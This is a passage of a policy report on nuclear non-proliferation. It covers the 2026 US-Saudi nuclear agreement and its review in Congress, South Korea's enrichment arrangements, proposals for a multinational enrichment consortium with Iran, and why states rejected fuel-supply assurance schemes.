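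The agreement may also make Iran harder to restrain. Trump has suggested that he wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, while Saudi Arabia could be discussing a plant of its own in two. Matthew Bunn, a proliferation specialist at Harvard, told NPR that Iran was less likely to accept intrusive inspections if its rival did not have to. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called the comparison a "false equivalency", because he believes Iran is determined to build a bomb and the IAEA would notice if Saudi Arabia tried. Iran's intentions are a fair reason to treat it more strictly, but they don't give it a reason to agree to stricter terms. Cornyn's confidence in the IAEA also depends on inspectors having access to the sites where any such work takes place.

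### The vote in Congress

Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026, which started the 90-day review. On 15 October, Merkley and Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a joint resolution of disapproval, which the Senate could vote on after 29 November, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

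That vote was still pending on 4 December. The agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both the Senate and the House voted to stop it. Aides from both parties expected a close result in the Senate, where the resolution needed only a simple majority. They doubted that opponents had the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Most Republicans supported the agreement, but several had reservations, including Kennedy, who called the idea that the Saudis would use it for peaceful purposes "an adorable thought".

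Other Republicans had changed sides. Jim Risch, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in November 2025 that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard, but a year later he was persuading colleagues to support one that did not. As a senator, Rubio had written a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment and adopt the Additional Protocol.

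Even if no resolution succeeds, the agreement might not start on time. Merkley said the two governments had yet to exchange several documents the agreement needs. Trump has also made it "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel in 2020. He kept that demand when he sent the text to Congress, as Gardner reported in *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026). The agreement does not mention the accords. Saudi Arabia has long refused to join them without a clear path to a Palestinian state.

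Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the sponsors have promised to keep trying to stop the agreement or add restrictions. Congress previously put conditions on export licences under the American agreement with China, and it could likewise make exports to Saudi Arabia depend on an Additional Protocol. A president could veto such a law, so Congress may have more influence over any later request to transfer enrichment technology than over the agreement.

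### South Korea's commission and the change of November 2025

South Korea's 2015 agreement with the United States takes a similar approach. It lets South Korea enrich uranium to below 20% if a high-level commission of the two governments agrees. The United States had worked against sensitive technology in South Korea since the 1970s and never wanted the country to use this option.

Trump reversed the policy on enrichment in November 2025, the same month he and Mohammed bin Salman announced the framework for the Saudi deal. According to Menton, the United States also became open to allowing reprocessing. By September 2026, the United States and South Korea were negotiating the scope of a South Korean enrichment programme, which the Arms Control Association reports will not include American technology. The scope matters because the 2015 ceiling would allow anything from a laboratory cascade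 to a large commercial plant.

South Korea has a much better commercial case for enrichment than Saudi Arabia. It runs a large fleet of reactors, builds them abroad and makes the fuel assemblies for Barakah, so a plant would have customers from the start. It also has an Additional Protocol.

Because the United States refuses to share its enrichment technology, South Korea would have to develop its own centrifuges or buy them from a supplier such as Urenco or Russia. Development would take longer and might fail, but if it succeeded, South Korean engineers would know how to design the machines and build more of them. That would give the country much more latent capability than a sealed plant would. The refusal would protect American secrets, but it could lead South Korea to master enrichment without needing foreign technology.

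### What each country gave and gained

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at home | Renounced | Possible after a study, with written US consent for uranium under the agreement | Possible if the joint commission agrees |
| Highest level | None | 5%, or up to 20% after a further study | Below 20% |
| American enrichment technology | None | Possible but not promised | Excluded |
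| Inspections | Additional Protocol | Basic safeguards and extra access to covered sites | Additional Protocol |

Saudi Arabia gave the United States a favoured place in its nuclear programme and accepted extra inspections at the sites the two would share. It may also have promised privately to wait before enriching uranium alone. In return, it kept the option to enrich, which the UAE gave up, avoided the Additional Protocol and got the United States to describe in writing how Saudi Arabia might obtain an enrichment plant. It has not made the far larger concession of recognising Israel.

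Holding out delayed Saudi Arabia's nuclear power program. The UAE ordered four reactors in 2009 and had all of them running by 2024, when Saudi Arabia had still not chosen a builder. The delay probably did less harm than it would have elsewhere, because Saudi Arabia has plenty of oil and gas, which generated about 99% of its electricity in 2023. The case for a Saudi enrichment plant was no stronger in 2026 than when the talks began in 2012, but Saudi Arabia had been able to wait until the American position changed.

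South Korea conceded more than Saudi Arabia. It accepted full inspections and kept buying its enrichment abroad while it waited for American approval, although it had the reactors to justify a plant. It gained political support for a programme it must equip without American help. South Korea is closer to being able to enrich on its own, but the Saudi case worries non-proliferation specialists more because Saudi Arabia has no reactors to supply, won't give inspectors the wide access that South Korea does, and has a leader who has said publicly under what circumstances he would want a bomb.

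## Proposals for a multinational enrichment plant with Iran

Iran already builds and runs its own centrifuges, a capability the other schemes are meant to keep from newcomers. Withholding the technology, or supplying it only in sealed machines, would therefore deprive Iran of little. Since 2005, Iranian, Russian and American officials and a group of academics have instead proposed that other countries take part in Iran's enrichment. Most of them accept that the uranium should be enriched only to the level reactors need and that foreigners should be able to monitor it. They disagree about whether the plant should be in Iran.

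### Russian fuel for Bushehr

Iran has one working power reactor, at Bushehr on the Gulf coast. Russia completed it and supplies its fuel, and the two countries agreed in February 2005 that Russia would take back the spent fuel. Iran is building a second reactor there and planning a third, also to run on Russian fuel, according to the Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*. On these terms, Iran needs no enrichment plant to run its reactors and does not keep the plutonium in the spent fuel.

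Iranian officials say they need enrichment at home as a backup, citing Eurodif, in which Iran paid for enriched uranium and never received any. In *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026), Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel and former Iranian nuclear negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian argue that the economic case for a backup is poor. They say that Russia, Urenco, China and France can fuel the world's reactors more cheaply than a small national plant could, and that no country needs to fear being cut off for political reasons. They give Russia's deliveries to Bushehr as an example.

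The example shows that Russia has been a reliable supplier. It is weaker evidence about what Iran could do if Russia stopped deliveries, because sanctions would make it hard for Iran to buy from Urenco or France. But a plant large enough to replace Russia's deliveries could also make almost twenty significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a year.

### The offers of 2005 and 2006

In 2005 Iran and Russia each proposed hosting joint enrichment. Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, had already offered to share Iran's enrichment technology with other Gulf states, according to Responsible Statecraft's *What exactly is 'shared uranium enrichment' anyway?*. That would have helped Iran's neighbours build their own plants. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad then told the United Nations that Iran was ready for a "serious partnership" with other countries in an enrichment programme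 in Iran.

In November 2005, Russia offered Iran joint ownership of an enrichment venture in Russia. Russia would run the centrifuges and keep the technology to itself, and Iran would not enrich at home. Iran dismissed the idea, discussed it again in early 2006 and then dropped it, because it would not accept a share in a Russian plant as a substitute for its own. Russia later founded the Angarsk centre without Iran.

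Iran proposed an international consortium again in 2008. Western governments showed little interest, mainly because they opposed any enrichment on Iranian soil (Sharifi, 2025, *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*). The Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies, had its own plan to provide enriched uranium to all the Gulf states. Mark Fitzpatrick, a non-proliferation specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, thought the council's plan would give Iran a face-saving way to forgo enrichment, but he added that Iran seemed more interested in the technology than in the fuel.

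### The plan by Mousavian and von Hippel

The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% but would have let the programme expand after fifteen years. Some academics saw multinational control as a way to keep a check on Iran once the limits expired. In *Building on the Iran Deal*, Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2015) proposed this for enrichment plants in the region. Ahmad and Snyder (2016) supported converting Natanz, one of Iran's two main enrichment sites, into a plant that Iran would share with some of its neighbours and one or more of the countries that had negotiated the deal.

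Trump left the deal in 2018, and Iran began enriching to higher levels. Mousavian and von Hippel (2023) took up the idea again in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October. According to a summary by Iran International, a London-based Persian-language broadcaster, Iran, Saudi Arabia and other interested countries in the region would oversee enrichment together under international safeguards. In *Beyond Iran*, Mousavian (2025) presented a Gulf consortium as the first of two steps towards a Middle East without nuclear weapons.

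The two men and colleagues at Princeton published a detailed version on 2 June 2025. The first members would be Iran, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and Turkey and Egypt could join later. *The Iranian Nuclear Development Issue and The Concept of a Middle East* (Kobayashi, 2026) quotes the proposed division of work. Iran would develop and manufacture the centrifuges and keep test cascades at its existing sites. Oman would host the enrichment plant. Saudi Arabia would mine or import the uranium, convert it to hexafluoride, store the enriched product and probably pay most of the cost. The UAE would house the headquarters and buy some of the fuel.

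Responsible Statecraft adds that Iranian technicians would operate the machines in the host country. The consortium would choose the centrifuge model without Iran's input. Iran would also dilute its highly enriched uranium to below 5% for use in its own reactor.

This plan reverses the usual black-box arrangement. Iran would have the know-how but no production plant, because the production cascades would be in Oman, which would not have the know-how. Iran therefore could not seize them by expelling foreigners. It would still have its test cascades, though, and the factories and engineers to build a secret plant.

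Even a small cascade can be dangerous if Iran keeps its existing stock of enriched uranium. Von Hippel and Mousavian estimate that a single cascade of 175 advanced centrifuges, fed with uranium enriched to 60%, could produce enough weapons-grade material for a bomb every 25 days. By the earlier calculation, the same machines would need about a year starting from 4% fuel and about three years starting from natural uranium. The plan therefore depends heavily on Iran diluting its stock.

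Putting the enrichment company's headquarters in the UAE could conflict with the country's 2009 promise to the United States, which covers enrichment-related activities as well as enrichment plants. The UAE might need American consent to manage the company from its territory.

The Princeton group wanted the UN Security Council to approve the consortium and the US Congress to ratify it, so that a later president could not leave it as easily as Trump had left the 2015 deal. Ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The group thought a Republican president who backed the agreement might get the votes, but Kobayashi considers the prospects for approval by the Security Council bleak because its members are so divided.

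### Iran's proposal of May 2025

On 11 May 2025, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, presented a different version to American negotiators in Oman, with Iran, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and possibly the United States as members. Iran would keep enriching uranium, but only to low levels, and the Arab members would receive the product. Representatives of the partner states would be on site permanently, and Americans might join them, Sharifi reports. *Iran's nuclear consortium idea*, from Shafaq News, puts the enrichment limit at 3.67% and says the arrangement would have no expiry date, unlike the 2015 deal.

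Accounts of the plant's ownership are less precise. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal*, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would be shareholders and might send engineers to the plant. It's also unclear who proposed the idea. Some reports credited Oman, while Iran's deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, said Iran had only received preliminary suggestions.

A 3.67% enrichment limit alone would do little to reduce Iran's latent nuclear capability. Enriching uranium to that level takes about 64% of the work needed to reach 90%, and about 740 kg of it is enough to produce one significant quantity if enriched further. Exporting the enriched uranium would do more, because it would prevent Iran from building up a large stock at home.

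Exports also worried some Iranians. Iran International reported that the newspaper *Farhikhtegan* asked where a Gulf state would store the uranium, and what Iran could do if the United States pressed that state to destroy it. Given Iran's experience with Eurodif, its government could reasonably ask the same questions.

### The American proposal of 31 May 2025

Three weeks later the United States gave Iran a proposal drafted by Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy. *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) describes its terms, based on the accounts of Iranian and European officials. The United States would help Iran obtain power reactors and would negotiate the construction of enrichment plants managed by a consortium of countries in the region. Meanwhile, Iran could continue to enrich at low levels.

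Iran would have to stop all enrichment at home once it began to receive "any benefits" from these promises. That could mean the start of work on a reactor or, perhaps many years later, the first delivery of fuel from the new plant. The proposal also did not specify which sanctions would be lifted or exactly what Iran would have to dismantle.

| | Location | Owners | Who runs the centrifuges | Enrichment limit | Does enrichment in Iran end? |
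|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2005 | Iran | Iran and foreign partners | Iran, with partners | Not specified | No |
| Russia, 2005–06 | Russia | Russia and Iran | Russia | Reactor fuel | Yes |
| Mousavian and von Hippel, 2023, as detailed in 2025 | Oman | Iran, Oman, Saudi Arabia, UAE | Iranian technicians, in the host country | Reactor fuel | Production ends, test cascades stay |
| Iran, May 2025 | Iran | Iran, with Saudi and Emirati shareholders | Iran, with partners on site | 3.67% | No |
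| United States, 31 May 2025 | Unspecified, but outside Iran | A regional consortium | The consortium | Reactor fuel; reportedly 3.67% in Iran until it stops | Yes, after an interim period |

### The dispute over location

The Iranian and American proposals of May 2025 both involved Iran's Arab neighbours, limited enrichment to low levels, and allowed some enrichment in Iran at first. But American officials said the consortium's plant could not be in Iran, while a senior Iranian official told the news site Axios that a consortium based anywhere else was "certainly doomed to fail". Araghchi said there would be no agreement unless the United States respected Iran's right to enrich.

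Iran had other reasons besides its reading of the NPT. It had spent billions of dollars on its two main enrichment sites, Natanz and Fordow. Officials told Fassihi and colleagues that closing them would be humiliating, and that the best of the hundreds of scientists there might emigrate while waiting for a new plant. Mousavian told Responsible Statecraft that Iran would see it as a "national humiliation" to be denied what other treaty members have.

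Omani and Saudi officials discussed putting the plant on an island in the Gulf, as von Hippel had suggested about ten years earlier. Iranian negotiators planned to ask for one of Iran's own islands, perhaps Kish or Qeshm. Iran could then say it was enriching on its own territory, and the United States could say the plant was not on Iranian soil.

A plant on an Iranian island would be easier to monitor and to bomb than one inside a mountain. But Iran would control the territory, so it could seize the plant much as it could seize one on the mainland. Seizure would be harder if the plant were on another country's island, but then Iran could not claim to be enriching at home. Proposing an island helped with the wording, but the two governments still had to settle who would control the site.

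### What a consortium would leave in place

Richard Nephew, a former US deputy envoy for Iran, and Patrick Clawson, who directs the Washington Institute's Iran programme, published the main objections days after the American proposal. They argued that an enrichment plant in Iran could lead to a bomb whoever owns or operates it. Iran could expel foreign staff or hold them hostage, and even American inspectors might end up as human shields. They concluded that the United States should assume Iran will one day take over any centrifuges on its territory, and should not relax its demands on numbers, stocks or monitoring just because the plant has foreign shareholders.

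A consortium could also spread technology. Nephew and Clawson wanted to bar Iran from receiving advanced centrifuges or any other foreign help with its fuel programme, because such help could build on what its engineers had already learned. They cited A. Q. Khan's theft of the Urenco partners' designs as a warning about sharing technology. Information could also flow from Iran to Saudi and Emirati engineers. Even *Let's make a deal*, which argues for a consortium, accepts Khan's case as a cautionary tale.

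Supporters reply that partners would make cheating easier to detect. Von Hippel told Responsible Statecraft that experts at Urenco visit one another's plants and that the governments make the decisions that could affect proliferation. Saudi and Emirati staff in Iran would similarly be a check alongside the IAEA, with their own reasons to be suspicious. Iran would also lose more by breaking out, because it would have to expel its neighbours' engineers and take over a plant they had helped to pay for, giving up their money and whatever protection against attack their presence had provided.

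The reply is reasonable about warning, but the value of that warning depends on where the plant is. If Iran took over a plant on its own soil sized to fuel one large reactor, it could make a significant quantity within days of re-piping the cascades. The partners would know at once but have little time to act. If the plant were in Oman, Iran would have to invade or get the host government's help to do the same. The partners would therefore be most useful if the plant were outside Iran, an arrangement Iran rejects.

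The aims of detecting cheating and containing know-how are also in tension. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has enrichment specialists like those Urenco's founders had. Their staff could count cylinders and watch the doors without much training, but they would have to learn how the cascades work to recognise a subtle change in them. Saudi Arabia would then gain some of the knowledge that American negotiators say a black box would keep from it.

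Nephew and Clawson also doubted that the region needed the fuel. The Gulf's five working power reactors, four at Barakah and one at Bushehr, need about 525,000 SWU a year, around 3% of Urenco's capacity. All five already have suppliers. Kobayashi thinks that Urenco and Eurodif succeeded partly because Western Europe had enough demand, which the Middle East lacks. *Let's make a deal* claims that a consortium would make Barakah's supply more resilient, but Barakah had contracts with three enrichment companies, and Iran has since attacked the UAE.

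Supporters have a better argument, which is that Saudi Arabia also wants to enrich uranium and a share in a joint plant might have satisfied it without a plant of its own. Mousavian argued that a joint plant would also end the inconsistency of the United States supporting Saudi enrichment while opposing Iran's. For this to work, Saudi Arabia would have to prefer a venture in which Iran supplied the technology to a plant built with the United States, which seems unlikely since the Saudi agreement with the United States in July 2026.

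### What happened to the idea after June 2025

The next round of talks never took place, because Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and the United States joined nine days later. Some supporters thought the strikes had strengthened the case for a consortium. *Let's make a deal* argued that Saudi Arabia might now fear being caught in another war more than it feared Iranian influence. In November Mohammad Javad Zarif, a former Iranian vice-president, described a regional network with an enrichment consortium and mutual inspections, open to Middle Eastern states that renounced nuclear weapons. But hardliners controlled Iran's parliament, and Kobayashi found at the end of the year that Middle Eastern governments had not yet seriously debated a consortium.

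The idea of a consortium returned in the talks of February 2026. Iranian officials described a plan to halt most of the country's nuclear work for three to five years and then enrich jointly with its neighbours, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. Iran would enrich only to 1.5%, for medical research, and would dilute its highly enriched uranium in stages. The United States wanted Iran to dismantle Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan permanently and hand over the uranium. On 27 February Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, reported "substantial progress" on the nuclear issues, but Israel and the United States attacked Iran the next day.

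Since the war began, the published and reported texts have dealt with how long Iran would stop enriching, to what level it could enrich afterwards and what would happen to its stock of enriched uranium. In April the United States asked for a 20-year halt and Iran offered three to five years, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *US, Iran Eye Interim Deal as Nuclear Talks Stall* (2026). Von Hippel and Mousavian wrote that month that Iran was still willing to accept multinational control of its enrichment but would not move the enrichment to a neutral country.

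The June 2026 memorandum does not mention a consortium. CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026) notes that American officials dictated the 14 points to reporters and that Iran had not officially released them. In the transcript in JNS's *Full text* (2026), the two governments leave "the issue of enrichment" to a final deal and agree that Iran will at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Enriching uranium from 4% to weapons grade takes about fourteen times as much work per kilogram as enriching it from 60%, but the diluted material would still be in Iran.

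Later proposals gave other countries a role in handling this stock but no share in a plant. In September, Iran offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60% and transfer it to a third party, sources told The National, an Emirati newspaper. A draft framework described in Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days* proposed either sending the uranium to a third country or diluting it, with China possibly guaranteeing the agreement.

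In November, the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported a new proposal from Qatar and Pakistan. According to *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026), the Trump administration had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67% on its own territory. *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (Sputnik, 2026) adds that IAEA inspectors would return, but the mediators had not settled what the inspectors could do. Neither account mentions foreign owners or partners at the plant.

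The Al Arabiya report relies on unnamed sources, and Iranian officials soon contradicted parts of it. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, denied that any talks were under way and said Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium while claiming ‘fair solution’* (2026) reports that Araghchi also called keeping the uranium in Iran a red line, though he thought a fair solution was possible. If this condition also covered newly enriched uranium, it would rule out Iran's own proposal of May 2025, which relied on exporting the enriched uranium to Arab partners.

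If the United States accepts enrichment in Iran, Iran will have little reason to offer a consortium, since it proposed one mainly to win that concession. The United States could still ask for partners on site to give earlier warning of a breakout. But Iran attacked Saudi Arabia and the UAE during the war, and neither has since publicly offered money or engineers for an Iranian plant.

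## Why few states accepted these schemes

There is no clear case of a government dropping a plan to enrich uranium because one of these schemes offered it something better. Most states with such plans stayed out, leaving the schemes with members that mostly had no plans to enrich.

| Scheme | What it asked | What it offered | Who joined | Did any state drop an enrichment plan because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
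| Fuel reserves and the British guarantee | A clean safeguards record and full payment | LEU after a cut-off, or a promise not to block exports | No known customers | No known case |
| Urenco, 1970 | Joint control, with a veto for each partner | Plants, shared technology and an equal vote | Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany | No, though it probably took the place of a purely German plant |
| Eurodif, 1973 | Money and a commitment to buy | A share of the output, without the technology | Belgium, Italy, Spain, Iran; Sweden left | Unclear for the three European partners; Iran later enriched |
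| Bush's proposal, 2004 | No enrichment or reprocessing | Reliable fuel at reasonable cost | Exporters never adopted it | No known case |
| Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, 2006 | Renunciation at first, later nothing | Fuel supply and removal of spent fuel | 25 members by 2008 | No known case |
| Angarsk centre, 2007 | A small payment and, by one account, no enrichment at home | Access to Russian enrichment, without the technology | Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Armenia | No known case |
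| "Gold standard" agreements, from 2009 | Legally binding renunciation | American nuclear trade | UAE, Taiwan | No, because neither was planning to enrich |
| Consortium with Iran, proposed from 2005 | Foreign partners and, in some versions, a plant outside Iran | A share in a joint plant | Nobody | No |

The usual explanations for why few states accepted these schemes concern the fuel market, the rights of states under the NPT, unequal treatment, competition among suppliers and the wish for latent nuclear capability itself. Each fits some of the cases.

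### A market that already supplied fuel

Most countries with reactors could buy enrichment from several companies under long contracts. The UAE had signed with three of them years before its first reactor started. The US Department of Energy knew of no complete disruption in the supply of low-enriched uranium. A utility has little reason to value a guarantee against a disruption with no known precedent, especially if the guarantee covers only a few reloads.

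After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, customers had to reconsider how few sellers there were. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States has one commercial enrichment plant, which is foreign-owned, and one commercial conversion plant, the Payne Institute's *The Uranium Fuel Cycle under a U.S. Nuclear Renaissance* notes. American reactor operators bought 15 million SWU in 2024, only 19% of it from the United States, Power Magazine reports. A US law now bans imports of Russian enriched uranium, and the government's power to grant waivers ends on 1 January 2028. At an industry conference in March 2026, one speaker warned of a shortage in the early 2030s, while another said that utilities had contracts covering their needs until about 2030.

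Countries with Russian-designed reactors are more exposed, because they need fuel assemblies made for those reactors as well as enriched uranium. In 2023, 42 such reactors were operating in 11 countries outside Russia, according to the Stimson Center's *Disruption and the Nuclear Industry*. Ukraine and four members of the European Union were moving to other suppliers, while Armenia, Belarus, China, Hungary, India and Iran kept their Russian contracts. Szegedi (2026), in *From Nuclear Spring to Fuel-Cycle Bottlenecks*, argues that security of supply depends on conversion, fuel fabrication and the licensing of fuel for particular reactors, as well as on uranium and reactors. The fuel bank's stock is already converted and enriched, but a customer would still have to arrange fabrication and licensing.

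There is little sign that doubts about the market made guarantees more popular. Such doubts should have had that effect if states had ignored guarantees because the market was reliable. Instead, customers turned to other sellers, as Ukraine did to Urenco, and existing enrichers, including Urenco, built more capacity. *China to operate two more large enrichment plants* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China began building two large centrifuge plants in late 2024 and could start them as early as late 2026. According to RSIS, countries are also considering national enrichment as a hedge against a supply shock. In Canada, whose present reactors burn natural uranium, plans for small reactors that need enriched fuel have started a debate about enriching at home, according to Policy Options.

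The fuel bank could not have helped much. The American shortage, if it comes, will result partly from the country's own ban, and the bank's 90 tonnes is less than 5% of what American reactors use in a year. The market explains why states saw no need for a guarantee while supply was good, but not why those that became worried looked first at national plants, which on price alone would be a poor choice for most of them.

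### What a national plant would cost

Miller (2017) writes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that enrichment is hard to justify economically for a small reactor programme, citing a 2008 study of Brazil and Argentina among other sources. The minimum programme size that would justify a plant depends on the price of buying enrichment and the cost of building and running the plant.

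Urenco's plant at Eunice cost about $5 billion for a capacity of 4.3 million SWU a year, which gives a rough building cost of $1,160 per SWU of yearly capacity. Spread over 30 years at 7% interest, that comes to $94 for each SWU produced. If a customer can buy enrichment for $200 per SWU, a national plant with the same building cost per SWU has $106 per SWU left to cover everything else. Many of those other costs, such as guards, licensing and a trained staff, are nearly the same for a small plant as for a large one. The plant breaks even when its output multiplied by $106 covers these fixed costs.

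| Fixed costs per year | Break-even capacity at Urenco's building cost | Break-even capacity if building costs 50% more |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 235,000 SWU, or 2.2 reactors | 420,000 SWU, or 4 reactors |
| $50 million | 470,000 SWU, or 4.5 reactors | 840,000 SWU, or 8 reactors |
| $100 million | 940,000 SWU, or 9 reactors | 1.7 million SWU, or 16 reactors |

One large reactor needs about 105,500 SWU a year and two need 211,000, so a country with one or two reactors would lose money in all of these cases. The assumptions also understate a newcomer's costs, because Urenco had decades of experience when it built Eunice, construction there began in 2006 at lower prices than today's, and the calculation leaves out the cost of developing a centrifuge. At a much higher market price of $300 per SWU, however, the cheapest plant in the table would pay for itself with two reactors.

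The loss would be small by a government's standards. With fixed costs of $50 million and Urenco's building costs, a plant for two reactors would cost about $28 million a year more than buying the same enrichment. Two 1,000-megawatt reactors generate around 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the plant would add less than 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thinking Big on Uranium and Iran* puts enrichment at only about 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity, though at $200 per SWU and 7 cents per kilowatt-hour it would be closer to 4%.

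A utility that has to compete will therefore buy its enrichment, but the price would hardly stop a government that wanted a plant for other reasons. A government worried only about supply could put the $28 million a year into a stockpile instead. Each year's money would buy more than a year's enrichment for one reactor, though not the uranium. When a country with two reactors and a secure budget insists on a plant, fuel security is unlikely to be its only motive.

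### The right to enrich

In June 2009 the IAEA's Board discussed three plans to assure fuel supplies: the agency's own bank, the Russian reserve and a German proposal for an enrichment plant under the agency's administration. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, refused to endorse any of them. In its statement, G-77 (2009), the bloc rejected attempts to discourage any peaceful nuclear technology "on the grounds of its alleged 'sensitivity'". It held that every state had a sovereign right to develop the fuel cycle, and that no assurance of supply should be designed to discourage states from doing so.

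The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries whose membership overlaps heavily with the G-77's, took the same view of the principle. Its foreign ministers, meeting in Malaysia, emphasised the right of all states to nuclear technology "without any discrimination", RFE/RL reported. Egypt sent the movement's positions to the UN Security Council shortly before the Council's September 2009 summit on non-proliferation (Non-Aligned Movement, *Identical letters dated 11 September 2009 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt*, 2009). The Council nevertheless urged the IAEA's Board to agree on fuel assurances as soon as possible (United Nations, 2009).

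The G-77 also had practical objections, some of them good. A supplier that cut off a customer for political reasons could claim a technical or commercial fault, and the customer would then not qualify for help. The supplier could also try to block the customer's request inside the IAEA. Finding a fabricator at short notice would be hard, especially since the reactor's manufacturer normally owned the design of the fuel assemblies. The plans offered nothing to countries whose reactors burn natural uranium, which encouraged the suspicion that the plans' real purpose was to limit enrichment. The bloc also objected to excluding any state with a safeguards report before the Board, because such a report might be based on allegations or on demands beyond the state's legal obligations.

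The dispute behind the principle is whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT covers enrichment. Miller takes the common reading that peaceful technology can include enrichment and reprocessing, which makes the article useful as political cover for a weapons programme. Sokolski and Squassoni, two American non-proliferation specialists, dispute that making nuclear fuel should count as peaceful. They argue that any country that makes it can produce bombs within weeks or months, and that inspections can do very little to prevent this. On their reading, Saudi Arabia and South Korea have no "right" to enrichment for Washington to recognise.

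Their point about inspections is sound, since safeguards can only warn of a breakout. But their restrictive reading of the treaty is hard to reconcile with practice. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all enriched under safeguards as non-nuclear-weapon states, and other members have not treated this as a breach. Long practice of that kind counts in interpreting a treaty. Even under the permissive reading, though, states have less than some of them claim. A right to enrich does not oblige anyone else to sell the equipment, and a state can agree not to exercise it, as the UAE did.

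The dispute over rights explains why states resisted schemes that required them to renounce enrichment. Jordan gave up an American agreement over this issue, and Canada and Australia insisted that the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership not restrict their rights. The dispute explains much less about schemes without that condition. The IAEA bank expressly protected the right to a national fuel cycle but kept the safeguards test that the G-77 had called unacceptable, and no Board member voted against it. Opposition faded once these rights were protected, but states gained no new reason to forgo enrichment.

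### Holders and customers

A state might give up enrichment if every other state did too, but refuse if some could keep it. Australia and Canada, both rich American allies with uranium to sell, objected to Bush's distinction between states that already had enrichment and those that did not. They were protecting their own interests more than those of developing countries, since the distinction would have left them permanently buying enrichment from others.

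In its agreement, the UAE accepted unequal terms, since it could not enrich while Germany, Japan and Brazil could. In return it asked for the clause on equal terms with its neighbours. It evidently cared more about its standing relative to Saudi Arabia or Egypt than about its standing in the world as a whole. South Korea has made a similar comparison with Saudi Arabia. According to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, the July 2026 agreement drew considerable attention in South Korea because it opened the possibility of enrichment on Saudi territory, while South Korea had earlier sought American consent in advance and failed to get it.

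As one remedy, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that every country give up independent enrichment, including those that already had it. An international agency would own the plants, which would have international staff, and the countries that already had the technology would keep the centrifuge design secret. Those countries would also pay half the cost of enrichment, to remove any profit motive or excuse for a national plant. They would get most of the subsidy back because they were the largest consumers of enriched uranium.

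Nobody has tried equal treatment, so there is no evidence from these cases on whether it would have won over more states. The states that already have enrichment technology would first have to want it, and they are moving away from it. The United States has awarded a contract for a pilot plant to make highly enriched uranium for military purposes, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials notes, and Britain has asked Urenco to help it make highly enriched uranium for submarines. Equal treatment would also matter little to Iran if it wants the technology for its own sake. Discrimination is most convincing as an explanation for states that had a commercial interest in enrichment or a neighbouring rival, but it does little to explain why a scheme like Urenco still has so few equal partners.

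### Competition among suppliers

A customer that dislikes one supplier's conditions can look for another. Miller cites several studies that find competition among nuclear exporters can set off a "race to the bottom" in the standards they require. The history of safeguards gives some support to this. The United States began requiring safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities in 1978, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt the same rule until 1992. Until then, a government could avoid the American condition by buying from a country that did not impose it.

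The American position in the nuclear market has weakened since then. In a policy brief based on Miller's article, the Belfer Center (2017) warned that a smaller role in nuclear trade leaves the United States less able to use that trade to enforce non-proliferation rules. Both Jordan's turn to Russia and the American decision not to demand renunciation from every country are consistent with that warning.

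But suppliers have competed far more over the conditions for reactors and fuel than over enrichment plants. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought enrichment or reprocessing technology abroad. According to Miller, American pressure stopped the sales or strengthened the safeguards on them in every case. Suppliers have shown similar restraint since 2004. Eleven of the twelve countries that made fuel rods for light-water reactors in 2017 belonged to the suppliers' group, as did all five main reactor exporters. This made an informal limit on enrichment sales easier to keep than a common rule on what customers must sign.

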